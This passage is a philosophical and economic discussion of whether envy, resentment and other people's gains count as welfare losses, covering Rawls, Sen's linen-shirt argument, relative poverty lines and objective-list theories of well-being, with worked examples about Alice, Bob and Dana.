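The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) makes a closely related distinction about kindness. People may be happy to see others happy, which he calls the "minding effect", or may care about others' welfare beyond any effect on their own happiness, which he calls the "concerning effect". Ng would count the first in social decisions but not the second. In the university example, the grandparents' joy counts but their wish for the boy to succeed does not. In the case of envy, Alice's unhappiness counts but her wish for Bob to have less does not.

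Even someone who counts only desires will find it hard to exclude the pain. Alice presumably wants not to feel sick when Bob talks about money. That desire isn't hostile, isn't about what Bob gets, and is clearly about her own life, so it counts under all the rules above.

If we count the pain, however, we may still favor the outcome that the hostile person wants. Suppose Bob's boat raises his wellbeing by 3 points over a year, and the sight of it lowers Alice's by 4. If we count her pain in full, the total is higher without the boat, which is the outcome she wished for, even though we excluded the wish itself. Williams also asked whether the prejudiced people's unpleasant experiences should count, not only whether their desires should.

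We could treat Alice's pain as a reason to help her but not as a reason to take anything from Bob. A friend could help her mind less, or she could find work she is proud of, and Bob would keep his boat. This is a claim about what we may do to Bob, so it doesn't require us to say that her pain is good or makes no difference to her life. Thomas Nagel takes a similar position in a passage Weinzierl quotes. He accepts that inequalities of status can cause a good deal of pain, but denies that a decent society should weigh that pain against its support for what is best.

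Someone who takes this way out has to explain why the pain of envy is different from other pain. If the engine of Bob's boat kept Alice awake, we would tell him to turn it off. The most plausible difference is that the noise would keep her awake whatever she thought of him, while her envy depends on her attitude to his having nice things. If such attitudes could justify taking his boat, how much he was allowed to own would depend on how well his neighbours liked him. Dworkin made much the same complaint about external preferences.

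Taking from Bob might not even relieve Alice's pain. Hare thought that if there are already other arguments against an inequality, removing it is probably a better way to remove envy than preaching against envy as a sin. But the philosopher Robert Nozick expected people to find something else to envy. If incomes became equal, Alice might start to mind that Bob is better looking. The online points experiment, in which people minded being behind even when the points were worthless, gives Nozick some support. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson adds that redistributing because of envy makes envious people feel worthless. Together, these points suggest that helping Alice directly might work better than making Bob poorer, but they are not a reason to ignore her pain.

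### Envy, resentment and excusable envy

Harsanyi excluded resentment along with envy and malice. If by resentment he meant any grievance about what others have, he excluded too much. Suppose Alice and Bob do the same job equally well, and Bob gets a pay rise because he plays golf with the manager. Alice is angry. She might be just as angry if Bob had earned the rise, but here she is also claiming that the firm has treated her unfairly, and we can check that.

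Adam Smith built this difference into his definition of envy, which Weinzierl quotes. Smith called envy a malignant dislike of the superiority of people who are "really entitled to all the superiority they possess". If Bob wasn't entitled to the rise, Alice's anger isn't envy in Smith's sense. John Rawls drew a similar line in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he treated resentment as a moral feeling. Unlike an envious person, someone who resents having less must believe that the others' advantage comes from unjust institutions or wrongful conduct, and be ready to say what the injustice is.

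Excluding both envy and spite can hide an injustice. Suppose a firm has 200 employees and secretly pays 80 of them 5,000 a year less than the rest for the same work. When the figures leak, those 80 each report a fall of half a point in job satisfaction. An analyst who excludes every loss caused by minding what others earn will remove the entire 40-point fall, which was the best sign that something was wrong, and the firm's survey results will look the same as if its pay had been fair.

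The 40 points still don't measure the injustice. Some of the 80 might not mind, perhaps because they never expected fair treatment, and the firm would still owe them 5,000 each. People can also resent a fair decision because they have misunderstood it. Resentment is a reason to look into how the firm set its pay, but what the firm should do depends on what the inquiry finds.

Rawls also described a case between ordinary envy and resentment, in which nobody has behaved wrongly but the envy is excusable. A person may have so much less than others that the difference wounds her self-respect, and we couldn't reasonably ask her to get over it. Alice, who can live comfortably on 40,000 next to a neighbour with 60,000, is probably not in this position. Dana, who earns 12,000, might be if she lived in a town where nearly everyone earned ten times as much and she was reminded every day how little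 she counted. The economist Marc Fleurbaey similarly sees nothing pathological in people who resent a low position and think it undermines their dignity.

Excusable envy weakens the argument for protecting Bob from his neighbours' attitudes. That argument treats an attitude as the envious person's own responsibility, which is fair enough if she could reasonably be expected to change it. If no ordinary person could live in Dana's situation without losing self-respect, the cause lies in her situation as much as in her attitude. Rawls thought self-respect was something everyone needs, whatever else they want. Dana's loss therefore counts because her self-respect matters, and not because envy has any claim to satisfaction. (Whether envy can also correctly register a loss of some other kind is a question for objective-list accounts.)

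Rawls dealt with envy in two stages. He first asked which principles of justice people would choose if they were not envious and didn't know their own position in society. He then asked whether a society built on those principles would produce so much excusable envy that it became unstable, in which case the people choosing would have to reconsider the principles. He expected that it would not. This order seems better than a single rule that either counts envy or ignores it. It keeps envy out of the initial choice of principles, but if a society makes large numbers of its members feel worthless, that is still evidence against the way it works.

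### Envy that a person disowns

So far, other people have decided which of Alice's feelings and wishes to count. The philosophers Dan Haybron and Valerie Tiberius suggest leaving more of the decision to her. In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), they argue that a government that promotes wellbeing should, out of respect for people, promote what they themselves see as good for them rather than assume a particular theory of wellbeing. It would promote pleasure for someone who believes in pleasure and excellence for someone who believes in excellence. Haybron and Tiberius call this view pragmatic subjectivism.

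Haybron and Tiberius's proposal covers a person's "personal welfare values", the values she regards as bearing on her own wellbeing, but not her mere preferences. Alice may prefer blue curtains and want a distant war to end without thinking that either has much to do with how well her life is going. If asked what does, she might mention her child, her friends, her garden and some peace of mind.

Suppose she also envies Bob and is ashamed of it. She wants him to have less, but she doesn't think that would make her life better, and she would get rid of the wish if she could. On Haybron and Tiberius's proposal, the wish is not one of her welfare values, so policymakers trying to benefit her have no reason to satisfy it. They can reach this conclusion without calling the wish antisocial or deciding whether it is really about Bob. If peace of mind is among her values, the pain of envying him still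 matters, and they should help her with it.

This differs from asking what Alice would want if she were fully informed. She may know everything relevant about Bob and still feel the wish. She disowns it because of her values, and more information might not change those values or the wish.

The proposal gives a different result for someone who is proud of her rivalry. Suppose Erin thinks that beating her colleagues is a large part of what makes her life worth living. Being ahead is then one of her welfare values, so when a colleague overtakes her, she loses part of what she regards as her good. On Haybron and Tiberius's view, a policymaker has no ground for telling her that she is wrong about her own wellbeing. But the view is about what benefits a person, and it doesn't follow that anyone should hold her colleagues back. To rule out holding them back, we still need an argument like Harsanyi's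 or Dworkin's.

In practice it would be hard to tell Alice from Erin. Envy is embarrassing, so some people will deny that it has anything to do with their wellbeing. Researchers could ask people what matters in their lives without mentioning their neighbours and see whether relative position comes up, but an embarrassed person could leave it out. Others might disown a justified grievance because they have learned to think of complaint as envy. So even if Alice told an interviewer that she was being petty about Bob's pay, it would still be worth asking her about the golf.

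## Scoring the loss on a capability account

Someone who uses a capability account asks whether Alice could do or be anything before Bob's rise that she can't now. They don't have to decide first whether she is envious or has a fair grievance. Amartya Sen explained in a lecture on poverty how other people's wealth can reduce what a person is able to do or be.

### Sen's argument and the linen shirt

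*Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) discusses a dispute about how to define poverty in rich countries. Researchers in York had used a fixed list of basic needs, and by that standard the share of the city's working class in poverty fell from 31% in 1936 to less than 3% in 1951. The Labour government's 1950 manifesto had already claimed that destitution was defeated. The sociologist Peter Townsend and others answered that Britain should judge poverty by how its people now lived, and Townsend, using a higher poverty line, counted one Briton in seven as poor in 1960.

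Sen agreed that Britain still had many poor people but thought the critics had explained it badly. If being poor just means having less than others, a man who can buy one Cadillac a day is poor in a town where everyone else can buy two. By that definition, a famine that cuts everyone's food by the same proportion doesn't increase poverty either.

Sen begins his argument with the example of a bicycle. He thinks a person's standard of living lies in her ability to get around on it, not in owning it or enjoying the ride.

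The next step is to hold an ability fixed and ask what goods a person needs for it. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of Europe in his own time a respectable day-labourer would be "ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt". The labourer needed the shirt to go out without shame, as a Roman could without linen, because of what other people wore.

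According to Sen, the labourer wants to avoid shame altogether, and whether he succeeds doesn't depend on how ashamed his neighbours are. His deprivation is therefore absolute in terms of what he can do, but relative in terms of what he owns. Sen compares this with Fred Hirsch's example of an uncrowded beach. Someone who keeps quiet about the beach needs to know something others don't, but only as a means to a quiet swim.

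The goods a person needs for other abilities can also depend on what others own. Sen cites the suggestion that a child in western Europe might need a television to follow school lessons, while a child in Tanzania could follow them without one. Where most families own refrigerators, food shops may change in ways that make life harder for a family without one. The goods needed for adequate nutrition vary much less between rich and poor communities, so on this account we should expect other people's wealth to matter mainly for taking part in society and keeping one's self-respect.

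The smartphone that Alice's clinic now requires is a present-day equivalent of Adam Smith's linen shirt. In the World Bank's *What Does Adam Smith’s Linen Shirt Have to do with Global Poverty?*, the economist Martin Ravallion notes that in many developing countries even very poor and visibly undernourished people have mobile phones. Their choice makes sense if they need a phone to find work or stay in touch with people who could help them, but it would be strange if a phone were a luxury.

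### Why the boat and the clinic get different verdicts

Sen's argument implies that other people's gains count as a loss for Alice only if they push the cost of a functioning beyond her means, or if someone takes a place she needs.

Let C be the yearly cost of a basic set of functionings in her town, such as eating properly, seeing a doctor and going out without shame. C depends partly on y\*, what the people around her typically have. A person with income y can't afford the whole set if

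y < C(y\*)

Suppose C is 11,700 and Dana, who earns 12,000, has moved to Alice's street, so she has 300 to spare. The clinic then goes online, and the phone and contract needed to use it add 540, raising C to 12,240. Dana is now 240 short and has to give up the doctor or something else in the set. Alice pays the same 540 out of 40,000 and can still do everything in the set.

Bob's boat leaves C at 11,700, so neither woman loses anything on this account, however much she minds. The clinic's decision does count as a loss because it stops people without smartphones from booking appointments, whereas the boat changes only what Alice sees from her window. This holds even if the boat upsets her for months and she forgets about the clinic in a day.

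| What happens | Alice, on 40,000 | Dana, on 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob buys a boat | No loss | No loss |
| The clinic takes bookings only online | Pays 540 but can still see a doctor | Can't afford the whole set |
| Bob's tutored child wins a university place | A loss if her child has no comparable alternative | A loss if her child has no comparable alternative |
| Bob's rise shows that the firm has passed her over | No loss from the news | No loss from the news |

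How much Alice's child loses by missing out on the university place depends on how we describe the capability. If the capability is going to university, the child still has it as long as another university accepts them. If it is becoming a doctor, and this was the only medical course the child could have joined, the loss is large. Either way, Bob's child has gained the place that Alice's child lost, and 100 children still get in. A capability account can count the loss without determining which child should have had the place.

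In the pay rise case, the firm's decision might limit what Alice can do, but learning about it doesn't. Knowing could even help her, because she can start looking for another job. By the same reasoning, a colleague's promotion may give Alice hope and cheer her up for years, but it doesn't count as a gain unless it also gives her new opportunities.

The rule counts only deprivation, the subject of Sen's lecture, so it records no loss for Alice, who can pay 540. This may seem wrong, because she has slightly fewer options than before the change, when she could have seen a doctor and also spent that money on a weekend away. A capability theorist who wants to count every option would record a small loss for Alice and a much more serious one for Dana.

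### Poverty lines that move with other people's incomes

Governments don't usually know C for each town, so they use poverty lines as a rough guide. An absolute line keeps the same real value everywhere. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) puts the extreme poverty line at $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. This is the median of the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries, rounded to the nearest ten cents. Those lines typically cover basic food, clothing and shelter, so the international line wouldn't reflect Dana's problem with the clinic.

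A strongly relative poverty line is a fixed share of typical income. The European Union, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty if they have less than 60% of the median income (World Economic Forum, 2021).

As Ravallion describes it, the economists Tony Atkinson and François Bourguignon proposed two poverty lines, one for physical survival and one for social inclusion, and a person escapes poverty only if she is above both. Suppose the survival line is 3 dollars a day and the inclusion line is half the average income. In a country where the average is 4 dollars a day, the inclusion line is only 2, so a person needs more than 3 dollars to escape poverty. Where the average is 20, the inclusion line is 10, so she needs more than 10.

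Ravallion objected that a poverty line proportional to average income implies that social inclusion costs almost nothing in a very poor country. But a socially acceptable shirt costs something everywhere, and presumably costs a poor person as much as anyone else. He and Shaohua Chen therefore proposed a "weakly relative" line, which stays at $1.25 a day until average consumption reaches $2 a day, then rises by $1 for every $3 of extra average consumption. Extended back to zero consumption, the sloping part starts at about $0.60, which Ravallion treats as the price of the linen shirt. By this measure, 47% of people in the developing world were relatively poor in 2005, down from 63% in 1981. About half of the relatively poor in 2005 were also below the absolute line.

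The World Bank introduced a similar measure, the societal poverty line, in 2018. In 2017 prices, the World Bank sets it, in dollars a day, at

max(2.15, 1.15 + 0.5 × median)

so the line is never below 2.15, which was then the international line. If the median income is 20 dollars a day, the societal line is 11.15. When the median rises by half, to 30, the line goes up to 16.15, an increase of 5 dollars or 45%. In a country where the median rises from 1.20 to 1.80, the line stays at 2.15.

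In June 2025 the World Bank (2025) moved its main poverty estimates to 2021 prices, though it still publishes a series in 2017 prices. The change raised the international poverty line to $3.00 a day and also changed the dollar values of the societal poverty line. But as long as the societal line has a slope of one half, it responds to the median in the same way. Once it is above its floor, a 50% rise in the median raises it by a quarter of the old median.

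The table shows how much each kind of line moves when typical income rises by half. Typical income is the mean for Ravallion and Chen's line and the median for the other two relative lines. Because the lines use different price years, the percentages are easier to compare than the dollar values.

| Line | Typical income rises from 4 to 6 a day | Typical income rises from 20 to 30 a day |
|---|---|---|
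| International line | No change | No change |
| Ravallion and Chen's weakly relative line | 1.92 to 2.58 (+35%) | 7.25 to 10.58 (+46%) |
| Societal poverty line, 2017 prices | 3.15 to 4.15 (+32%) | 11.15 to 16.15 (+45%) |
| 60% of the median | 2.40 to 3.60 (+50%) | 12.00 to 18.00 (+50%) |

When everyone's income rises together, whether someone still counts as poor can depend on the choice of poverty line. Suppose someone has 11 dollars a day where the median is 20, and all incomes rise by half, taking hers to 16.50. She moves from just below the societal line to above it, but remains below 60% of the median. Sen objected that purely relative measures tend to discount gains everyone shares. The societal line also discounts them, but not completely.

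Bob's rise alone wouldn't move the societal line if he already earned the median or more, although it would slightly raise a line based on the mean. The median seems better for a case like the clinic, which changed its system only when nearly all its patients had smartphones. A line based on the mean may be better when a few very rich people push up the price of land.

Whether Alice or Dana falls below the societal line depends on the country's median income. If each lives alone and we treat their incomes as 2017 dollars, Dana has about $33 a day and falls below the line once the median exceeds about $23,000 a year. Alice falls below it once the median exceeds about $79,000 a year.

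A count of people below a line also leaves out those who were already poor and have fallen further behind. To include them, Sen had proposed the measure

P = H[I + (1 − I)G]

H is the share of people below the line, I is their average shortfall as a fraction of the line, and G is the Gini coefficient of their incomes, which is zero if all the poor have the same income and rises with inequality among them. Suppose a tenth of a town's people are poor, the line is 10 dollars a day, the poor have 7 on average and G is 0.1. P is then 0.037. If other people's spending pushes the line up to 11, and nobody's income is between 10 and 11, the number of poor people stays the same but P rises to about 0.043. Their incomes haven't changed, but they are now further from being able to take part.

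### What the lines leave out

The societal line measures the cost of taking part only indirectly, because the Bank derived it from countries' own poverty lines, which tend to be higher where the median is higher. The World Economic Forum attributes this partly to the higher cost of participation in richer countries. But it also reflects how some countries define poverty. The World Bank's *Replicability package for PRWP* (2025), the files behind its 2025 estimates, describes filling gaps in the list of national poverty rates with European and OECD figures based on 60% of the median. In a country that uses that definition, the poverty line rises automatically with the median, regardless of what it costs to see a doctor.

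Sen raised a similar problem with British research that used the level of state benefits as the poverty line. When the government raised benefits, the line went up and more people counted as poor. He thought a measure of poverty could hardly be right if it fell when the government cut help to the poor.

A national line also ignores differences in what people can do with the same money. These differences matter in rich countries because, as Sen points out, many of the poor there are old or disabled. A patient with failing eyesight might own a smartphone and earn well above the line but still be unable to book an appointment.

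*A Philosophical Review of Poverty* (Wolff, Lamb and Zur-Szpiro, 2015) concludes that redefining poverty as a lack of capabilities makes it very hard to measure and disconnects it from over a century of research on low incomes. It favours keeping the traditional concept and accepting that people who aren't poor may still lack important capabilities. This seems sensible for national statistics, but the clinic's effect is easier to measure, because a researcher can ask how many patients could book before the change and can't now.

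### The dispute between Townsend and Sen

Townsend thought that society keeps creating new needs, and that this leaves no room for absolute needs. In a 1979 passage that Sen quotes, Townsend suggested that, without a better criterion, the standard of sufficiency should rise or fall with average real incomes. Sen answered that a need can be absolute without staying the same over time. He also thought that Townsend's estimates of what people must spend to take part in their community were estimates of what it costs to meet the same absolute need in different places.

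Bao and Liao (2022), in *Capability Approach*, quote from Townsend's 1985 reply to Sen's lecture, in which he called one passage "wholly unacceptable". Sen had written that starvation is poverty regardless of how people compare with others. Townsend took Sen to be ranking food above other needs, and complained that Sen gave no scientific criteria for identifying needs or deciding which come first. Townsend added that people in every society sometimes put other drives ahead of hunger.

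Sen replied that we should judge a person's deprivation in absolute terms, not just by comparing it with other people's. If she can't satisfy her hunger, she is no less poor because her neighbours are hungry too. Bao and Liao suspect that Townsend was attacking a straw man, since Sen never said that food matters more than every other need. They seem right, because Sen was denying that the hungry person's rank could determine whether she is poor.

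Townsend's point about behaviour is still a good one. Ravallion notes that very poor households often seem to spend a lot on festivals and celebrations, which help maintain the networks they depend on in hard times. Sen can accept this, because taking part in a festival is also something a person can do. But Townsend's demand for criteria is harder to meet, because Sen needs a way to decide which abilities belong in C.

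*Poverty as Capability Deprivation* calls the debate "ill-tempered" and reports that both men later admitted it had not been very illuminating. In the clinic case, the two men would probably agree that Dana needs money for a phone.

Townsend's working rule and Sen's argument would lead to different poverty lines if incomes and the cost of taking part moved separately. Suppose all incomes in a town rise by half, but prices and customs stay the same. Townsend's rule raises the poverty line by half, while Sen's argument gives no reason to raise it until people need more money to do the same things.

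Suppose a recession halves everyone's income. The income rule would halve the poverty line too, even though the clinic still takes bookings only online. Sen's example is the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, when people suddenly had far less but their needs didn't immediately fall to match. Sen's capability account handles both cases better, and Townsend offered the income rule only as a fallback.

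### Does shame bring envy back in?

The linen shirt example is awkward for an account that ignores how Alice feels about Bob's boat, because shame is also a feeling. If living without shame is a capability, and seeing the boat makes Alice ashamed of her own empty driveway, then she seems to have lost a capability. The account would then count her feelings about the comparison as a capability loss.

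Defenders can avoid this by defining the capability in terms of how other people treat her. Smith explained that people took the lack of a linen shirt as a sign of disgraceful poverty, which they assumed only extremely bad conduct could cause. A labourer without one might therefore lose his good name, and perhaps his work, even if he felt no shame. Nobody treats Alice differently for not having a boat, so she still loses no capability, even if she feels ashamed.

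This definition also covers people who have adapted to being looked down on. Even if Dana no longer minds the receptionist's sneers, she still can't visit the clinic without being humiliated.

But it leaves out some people whom Sen's wording includes. Suppose everyone treats Dana kindly, and she still can't bring herself to go out in her old clothes. She isn't free from shame, but nobody has excluded her. A defender could say she needs help with her shame, but her neighbours' wealth hasn't deprived her of a capability. That reply is less convincing if anyone in her position would feel the same.

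Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities is worded more carefully. It includes affiliation, which covers having "the social bases of self-respect and non-humiliation" and being able to live as someone equal in worth to others. The phrase "social bases of self-respect" comes from John Rawls. A society can give people equal rights and require its officials to treat them with respect, but it can't guarantee that they will think well of themselves. Alice may have the social bases of self-respect even if she feels small next to Bob, while Dana may lack them if the clinic treats patients without smartphones as a nuisance.

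In his lecture, Sen preferred to look at self-respect itself rather than its social basis, because he wanted to assess people's lives and not just the means society gives them. That is a good reason for the bicycle, since its owner may be unable to ride it. But looking at self-respect itself makes it harder to exclude envy, because Bob's boat might lower Alice's opinion of herself without changing how anyone treats her.

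*Reasoning About Development* (Wells 2013) gives a lack of these social bases as an example of "relative poverty" that is absolutely real, even in a rich country with an effective welfare state. These bases could also matter to people who aren't short of money. The 80 employees whom the firm secretly pays less for the same work may all be able to afford everything in C. On Nussbaum's list they could still have a complaint, because the firm treats their work as worth less than their colleagues'. Alice might have a similar complaint if her manager gives pay rises to the people he plays golf with.

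Because this capability is defined by how others treat Alice, the verdict on the boat can change. If the families on her street start to avoid people who don't own a boat, she needs one to be accepted there, just as the labourer needed a shirt. It seems right to count exclusion, but rich people can exclude one another over very expensive things.

### Can someone with plenty of money be poor?

Suppose Alice moves to a ski resort where almost everyone she meets earns 400,000. They meet at a club that costs 15,000 a year and go away together for weekends that cost 2,000 each. She can't afford to keep joining them and is embarrassed whenever she has to refuse an invitation. If poverty means being unable to appear in public without shame or to take part in the life of one's community, Alice now seems to be poor, although she earns more than three times as much as Dana.

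Peacock (2017), in *An Embarrassment of Riches and a Surplus of Shame*, calls people in this position the "affluent poor". The difficulty arises because the reference group is a community, and some communities are very rich. A working version of the paper argued that anyone who accepts the capability perspective should also accept this category, because the perspective entails it.

Sen said it would be absurd to call the man with one Cadillac a day poor, because having less than others doesn't prove poverty unless we also know something about how well a person lives. But Alice can't join in what everyone around her at the resort does, and that is a fact about how she lives. So the Cadillac example alone isn't enough to answer Peacock.

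Smith's definition of a necessity gives a better answer. He meant things that the custom of a whole country makes it indecent for respectable people, even "of the lowest order", to be without. The people who clean the ski club are respectable without being members, so membership isn't a necessity in Smith's sense. The societal poverty line avoids the problem in a similar way, because it depends on the national median, not on incomes in the resort.

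We can also ask whether Alice has a real alternative. If she can make friends who don't ski, or move back to her old street, she is still free to take part in social life. Dana, however, can't avoid the clinic's booking system by choosing different friends.

This reply doesn't help someone who can't leave, such as a child whose parents have moved to the resort for work. Perhaps we should say that he lacks something valuable without being poor. Most of us would think a child who misses the skiing is much better off than one who misses meals. But to make that judgment within the capability account, we have to decide which capabilities matter most.

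### Who decides what is on the list

The choice of capabilities can determine whether a comparison effect exists. Dana's basic set cost 11,700 before the clinic changed its system. If the set had left out birthday presents worth 250, it would have cost 11,990 with the smartphone included, and she could still have afforded it. If it had kept the presents and added a holiday worth 400, she would have been 100 short even before the clinic's change.

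Wolff and colleagues note that Sen doesn't give a list of central capabilities, although he names some important kinds of freedom, such as political freedom and protection from destitution. He wants the public to take part in shaping policy. Bao and Liao also prefer to leave the set open, since different societies need different things, and think it would be hard to put a fixed list into every country's constitution, as Nussbaum proposes. *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* is more critical of both Sen and Nussbaum, arguing that neither has shown that the approach can produce a public standard of justice able to compete with standards based on resources.

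Nussbaum keeps the list general and lets each country work out the details and set the thresholds. The list gives people like Dana some protection. If the town voted on what to include, residents with smartphones might not think it important that people without one could see a doctor. Because health and the social bases of self-respect are already on the list, they would have to explain how Dana could get an appointment. But the list is too general to settle whether a basic life includes birthday presents.

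Residents who can't agree on the details can still check how much their disagreement matters. The clinic's change makes the set unaffordable for Dana if it originally cost more than 11,460 and no more than 12,000, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the cost falls in that range. The change could make the set unaffordable for Alice only if it originally cost more than 39,460, and no plausible list of basic functionings costs that much on a street where Dana nearly manages on 12,000.

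## Scoring the loss on an objective-list account

Published objective lists are short and overlap a lot. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) proposes six goods. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives five examples of goods on the kind of list Derek Parfit discussed in 1984, and *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) gives almost the same five.

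| Good | Fletcher | *The Elements of Well-Being* | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Yes | If significant | Yes |
| Friendship or loving relationships | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pleasure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | Not listed | If about important matters | If meaningful |
| Autonomy | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Happiness, self-respect and virtue | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

Nussbaum's similar-looking list names things people should be free to do or be, whereas these lists name the goods themselves. Fletcher suggests that knowledge could be left out because, when knowing something is good for a person, she may have achieved an intellectual goal or exercised an intellectual virtue, and a separate entry would then count the same good twice.

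Bob's pay rise takes none of these goods from Alice, so by default an objective-list account implies that she has lost nothing. The Underground Thomist, a blog in the natural-law tradition, explains this by contrasting wisdom with water. If Bob diverts a shared river onto his land, Alice has less water, but his becoming wiser leaves no less wisdom for her.

Money isn't on any of the lists either. If Bob spends his extra 20,000 on a boat he never enjoys or learns to sail, the account records no gain for him and no loss for Alice.

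### Losing friendship, health or self-respect

Suppose Alice and Bob used to eat together every Friday. After his rise he suggests restaurants she can't afford, she starts making excuses, and within a year they have stopped meeting. Both have lost something on all three lists. The loss counts even if she ended the friendship out of envy.

Dana's trouble with the clinic shows how this account differs from a capability account. She loses a capability as soon as the clinic moves its bookings online. But if she stays healthy all year without seeing a doctor, she may lose nothing on Fletcher's list, and on the other two lists she loses at most some autonomy.

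If she does fall ill, her illness counts only through its effects on other goods, such as work she can't finish, because none of the three lists includes health. Other philosophers do include it. Protasi, in *The Things We Envy*, gives health as an uncontroversial example of a good, alongside beauty and meaning.

Fletcher's list includes self-respect, so he can count the loss of self-respect that makes envy excusable for Rawls. Rawls expected envy to be worse when the gap is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* points out that most writers since Aristotle have thought the opposite, that people envy those they see as competitors. If they are right, a colleague's extra 20,000 might damage Alice's self-respect more than a billionaire's yacht would.

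### Pleasure as one item among several

Since all three lists include pleasure, Alice's envy can make her worse off by making her days less pleasant. Fletcher argues that hedonism is an objective-list theory with only one item. A hedonist and a defender of a longer list can therefore agree on how much pleasure Alice has lost, but they disagree about how much of her welfare depends on it.

Fletcher lists only what is good for people and leaves what is bad for them to other work. This matters for envy because pain is more than the absence of pleasure. If Alice used to enjoy a novel in the evenings and now broods about Bob, she loses pleasure. But if she used to sit bored in front of the television, she may lose hardly any pleasure, even though she now feels much worse. To count this harm, the account needs a second list, of what is bad for people, that includes pain.

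A fall in life satisfaction alone, like that of the neighbours in the Kenyan trial, may not count as a loss. On the lists in *The Elements of Well-Being* and Rice, it counts only if it damages something else on the list. On Fletcher's list, the answer depends on whether happiness includes being satisfied with one's life.

### Has Alice achieved less if Bob does better?

Suppose Alice has made pots for ten years. Bob spends part of his pay rise on lessons and a kiln, and two years later his pots are better than hers, though hers are as good as ever. Whether her achievement has shrunk depends on how we measure it.

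We could use a fixed standard, such as how thin and even the walls of a pot are. Bob's progress then makes no difference to Alice's score.

We could also ask how hard the work was for her. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises a theory on which an achievement is a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in some product. The product needn't be valuable. Climbing Everest is an achievement even though standing on top is no use to anyone, but getting there by helicopter isn't, because it is easy. Winning a lottery isn't an achievement either, unlike winning at chess. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, but not for most other people.

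Bradford thinks achievement is good for people because overcoming difficulty exercises the will and acting competently exercises reason, and both are characteristically human capacities. On this theory, a life spent raising a family or running a small farm can contain as much achievement as one spent running a company. Bob's success therefore does not reduce the value of Alice's ten years of pottery.

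Bradford's theory has an odd implication for participation costs. If the clinic's booking system makes it very hard for Dana to see a doctor, then managing to see one becomes an achievement, and her neighbours' smartphones seem to have benefited her. Bradford considers a similar objection about the difficulty of washing clothes by hand, and answers that we usually have more valuable achievements to pursue. The same answer works for Dana, who could have put the effort into something she cared about.

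Even on this theory, Bob can deprive Alice of an achievement if she is trying to beat him. Suppose the town's annual show gives one prize, and Alice would have won it if he hadn't entered. She loses the achievement of winning, though not the achievement of making the pots. The same is true of the university place. Competition for places can therefore deprive someone of an achievement even if achievement itself isn't comparative, because only one person can reach the goal.

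The remaining possibility is that achievement depends directly on what others do. Suppose a potter counts as excellent if she is in the best tenth of the potters in her town, which has 40. Alice was fourth, and so excellent, until Bob overtook her. Now she is fifth and no longer excellent, although her work hasn't changed. If excellence is good for her, she has lost something, even if she never sees Bob's pots.

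### Can envy correctly register a loss?

Philosophers call an emotion "fitting" if things are as the emotion presents them. Fear of a dog, for example, is fitting if the dog is dangerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, envy most plausibly presents the difference between two people as bad for the one who has less. So if Alice's envy is fitting, the difference between her and Bob is bad for her.

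Most objective accounts imply that Bob's gain is not a loss for Alice, because how well her life goes depends on what she has, not on what Bob has. Kant similarly objected that envious people judge their well-being by comparing it with other people's instead of by what it is worth in itself.

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson disagree. As Protasi explains, they see emotions as responses that evolution shaped to fit common human concerns, and the concern behind envy is relative position. People find it very hard to stop caring about their position, and much else that they feel depends on that concern. D'Arms and Jacobson also argue that position really is important. Promotions and sporting success depend on it, and so does excellence, which is part of a flourishing life. How fast a sprinter must run to be excellent depends on how fast her contemporaries run. If they get faster,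 she can stop being excellent without slowing down, and her envy of them is then fitting.

This doesn't mean she should act on her envy, or even feel it. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, compares envy with amusement. A virtuous person might not laugh at a racist joke that really is funny, and likewise might not envy everything that is enviable.

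Protasi thinks D'Arms and Jacobson could have gone further, and separates two claims. One is that we judge how good something is by comparing. Doctors check a child's growth against charts of other children's heights, and a father who would have seemed good enough fifty years ago might not seem so today. The other is that how good something is can itself depend on comparison. An honour that everyone received would not be much of an honour, and a degree from a famous university is valuable partly because few people can get one.

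Protasi adds that many other goods have positional aspects. Good health, for example, helps people compete for jobs. In surveys, people say they would accept being less intelligent or attractive if that put them further ahead of everyone else. But she thinks the warmth of a fire or an unexpected caress is good whatever others have, and perhaps knowledge and meaning are too.

The examples don't all support the stronger claim. If health helps Alice get a job, being healthier than other applicants is useful to her, but it doesn't follow that her health is a greater good because theirs is worse. The survey answers have the same problem. Protasi notes that many respondents explained their choices by describing life as a competition in which anyone who isn't ahead falls behind. Honours are a better example, because being singled out is part of what an honour is.

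Envy can also be fitting when the envier has lost nothing. Protasi imagines envying a sibling who has learned to forgive a difficult parent. The envy is fitting because the envier lacks something valuable, and it may lead her to learn to forgive too. But she lacked it before her sibling changed, so her sibling's progress has taken nothing from her. To show that Bob's gain has harmed Alice, we would need to show that she would be better off if he lost it again, even if she got nothing in return. That could be true if his gain is first place at the town show, but not if it is the ability to forgive.

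Protasi leaves wealth and status symbols off her list of real goods. On her view, then, Alice's envy of Bob's boat isn't fitting, though her envy of his pots might be.

*The Politics of Envy*, by Archer, Thomas and Engelen, sets out a separate argument, made by the philosopher Christopher Morgan-Knapp in 2014, that envy of other people's wealth is never fitting. He thinks envy presents a difference as bad for the envier, as undeserved and as reflecting badly on her worth. The last two can't both be true, on his view, because Bob's rise reflects badly on Alice's worth only if he deserved it in some way. The philosopher Miriam Bankovsky replies that where people base their self-esteem on wealth, even an undeserved rise can reflect badly on Alice's self-esteem.

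Neither side settles whether Alice has lost anything. Morgan-Knapp accepts that Bob's money can be bad for her when they compete for scarce goods, so her loss could be real even if her envy is unfitting. His argument also assumes that envy includes a complaint about what people deserve. Most philosophers reserve that complaint for resentment, and without it there is no contradiction.

### Is rank part of excellence or only evidence of it?

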